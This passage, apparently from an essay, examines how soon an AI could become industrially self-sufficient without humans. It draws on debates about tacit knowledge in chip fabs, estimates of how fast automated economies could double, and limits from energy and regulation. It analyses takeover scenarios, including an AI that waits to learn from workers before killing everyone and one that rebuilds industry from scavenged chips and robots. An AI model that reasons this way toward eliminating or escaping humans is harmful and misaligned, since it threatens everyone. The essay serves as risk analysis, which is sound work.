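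Lee and Cotra would also look for different warning signs. Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular, because he expects specialised machines to do most of each job while people supply them with parts and repair them. In that case, automation could advance very quickly without making AI self-sufficient. Cotra would be impressed by any kind of robot that took over more of the supply chain. Lee's test seems better for full self-sufficiency, since the last few tasks are likely to be awkward and varied, which suits a general-purpose body. But specialised robots could be enough for an AI that only needs to get by with a few people.

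### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

Lee asks us to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves behind all the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to get the chip factories running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings a machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of it isn't in the textbooks.

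Cotra gives two replies. Chips are in such demand that automating this work would be profitable, so companies could train AI to do it before anyone disappears. Or the AI might be a good enough learner to pick up the job from the textbooks and some trial and error, even if it did the work badly at first.

Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, added that people who want to move chip production to the United States complain of a shortage of trained workers. Lee wasn't convinced that this makes automation so attractive. He expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that the remaining staff are there largely because they know how to handle unusual faults. If so, the most valuable knowledge would also be the hardest to turn into training data, because these faults are rare and all different.

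Trial and error is slow in this industry too. A wafer spends around three months in an advanced factory and goes through hundreds of steps. If an AI had to see finished chips before it could correct each mistake, ten rounds of correction would take two and a half years. Engineers can speed this up by measuring wafers along the way and trying several settings at once, and a very capable AI could presumably do this better. The work might well take years rather than decades, but it is hard to see how it could be done in days.

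While human workers are still on the job, an AI can watch them, question them and read their machines' records, and it can copy what it learns without loss. Once they are gone, it has to rediscover whatever it failed to ask about. Lee's thought experiment therefore counts strongly against an AI that kills everyone early, but much less against one that waits.

### The industrial explosion

In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in which an economy could grow faster as machines take over the work. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robots and factories could then copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. The third stage is nanotechnology, similar to the molecular manufacturing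 that Drexler proposed.

The tenfold rise looks optimistic. Workers in rich countries produce more than ten times as much as workers in very poor ones, but much of the difference comes from better equipment, which would have to be built first.

The estimate for robot factories has more support, because Binder reaches a similar figure by a different method. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which show what every industry buys from every other. The basic calculation can be shown with a single imaginary industry, in which $60 worth of factories produces $100 worth of goods a year. Of this, $50 goes on materials and energy and $6 on replacing worn-out equipment. The other $44 can go into new factories, so the industry grows by 44/60, or 73%, in a year and doubles in about 15 months. If people consume half of the $44, it grows by 37% a year and doubles in a little over two years.

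Binder does the equivalent for 402 American industries at once, using tables from 2017. Von Neumann had shown how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If the owners reinvested only half of what they produced, output would double every 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive would hardly change the result, because they make up a small share of the total.

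The present economy grows much more slowly because there is no point in building factories without people to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing what wears out. If factories could also make their own workers, this limit would disappear, and growth would not need any new inventions. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. Binder's calculation suggests one reason, which is that growth in software can fade out if each new idea is harder to find, whereas building a second factory requires no new ideas.

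Growth would start more slowly than these rates suggest, because there are few robots today and a shortage of machine tools to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years of the first AI that can do all human cognitive work. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that output could eventually double every few months, or even every few days or weeks, since some living things reproduce that quickly. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling. These faster rates depend on technology that nobody has built. Lee notes that engineers have built excellent aeroplanes but still can't build a bird, and he thinks that matching what living bodies can do might take decades of work on an entirely different kind of technology.

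Binder's figure for existing technology is the best supported of these estimates, but it assumes that robots could replace human workers, which Lee doubts. The tables record purchases, such as how much steel a car factory buys. They don't record tacit knowledge or whether a robot could do the steelworkers' jobs.

Binder considers what would happen if a few tasks still needed people. If robots could do everything except one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. If output doubled every year, this would take a little over four years, and he expects someone to have automated the remaining task by then. He may be underestimating how long it takes to retrain and relocate workers. Lee expects robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, which by the same reasoning would leave room for output to grow between 20-fold and 100-fold. Much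 of an industrial explosion could therefore happen while AI still depended on people.

### Energy, materials and regulation

Energy would not limit this growth for some time. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that people use the equivalent of about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times what people use now. Binder thinks that, at today's costs, an economy that stopped using fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

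Repeated doubling would still use up even a huge surplus quickly, since a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that fusion plants producing half as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight would warm the planet by tens of degrees. That is about 5,000 times as much power as people use now, but an economy that ran on fusion and doubled its power use every year would reach it in a little over 12 years. Solar panels would cause less of this warming because they mostly use energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

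Materials are a similar case. Binder notes that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out, but there is plenty of iron, aluminium and silicon. But opening a mine in a rich country often takes more than ten years, partly because companies have to find the ore and get permission to dig it up. AI could probably speed up exploration, but governments would still decide whether to grant permits.

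Binder accepts that regulation would slow the build-out but doubts that it could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring one would take the business, and a country that held back would fall behind others in wealth and weapons. A two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This argument is persuasive about rivals that fear each other, but less so about ordinary local opposition, which has kept many rich cities from building profitable housing for decades. A government might override such opposition, but it would first have to believe that its survival was at stake.

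### Rebuilding from what is left

Steven Byrnes thinks an AI could do without humans much sooner than any of these forecasts imply. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that almost as soon as the new kind of AI he describes existed, it could kill everyone and "bootstrap" its way back to running the world "after very little prep work". He finds this much more plausible if enough chips already exist to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, as he expects they will.

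Supporters of this view sometimes describe an extreme case in which everyone dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots search nearby houses for chips and panels, and each new chip runs another copy of the AI. They build more robots from car parts and repair one another. Sceptics object that the power grid would fail within days or weeks, but solar panels can work without the grid once rewired, and they last 25 or 30 years. Graphics chips can also last for decades if they stay cool and free of dust.

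This AI starts with very low closure, because it can make only a small share of the parts it needs, but it has an enormous stock of the parts it can't make. The old chips are like the imports in the lunar example, except that they all arrive at the beginning. The AI can therefore grow quickly until it has used them up, and it has to learn to make new ones before too many of the old ones fail. If ten million good chips survived and half of them failed every 20 years, more than a million would still work after 60 years. So even if Lee is right that restarting the chip factories would take decades, the AI might have enough time. Batteries and the electronics that connect solar panels would probably fail sooner, but they are much easier to make than advanced chips.

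A more serious worry is that each robot built from scrap might be clumsier than the one that built it. The Tasmanians may have lost skills through imperfect copying. Software avoids that problem, but a robot with worn gears and badly fitted joints could still make worse parts for the next one. People once worked their way from crude tools to precise ones, so the decline isn't inevitable. But they could feed themselves in the meantime, and their hands didn't get worse with each generation of tools, as the robots' hands might.

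The AI might also manage with a simpler chip industry than the present one, which companies have designed to keep costs down. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complex machines ever made. An electron beam can draw even finer patterns with much simpler equipment, but is far too slow to be profitable. An AI with no customers could fill warehouses with these slow machines. It would still need very pure silicon, vacuum pumps, special chemicals and the skill to use them. Without a complete list of parts, like the one the NASA team wanted for its factory, it is hard to tell whether a few thousand improvised robots could build this simpler industry.

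Byrnes's argument also relies on his guess that a human-level AI could run on something like one gaming graphics card. Today's largest models need far more. A server with eight of the chips companies use to run them draws around 10 kilowatts, and powering it day and night would take well over a hundred rooftop solar panels, plus batteries. An AI that needed such a server could still keep running on a private power supply it had prepared in advance. Without one, it would have to use whatever robots it already had to restore part of the grid before its backup generators ran out of fuel.
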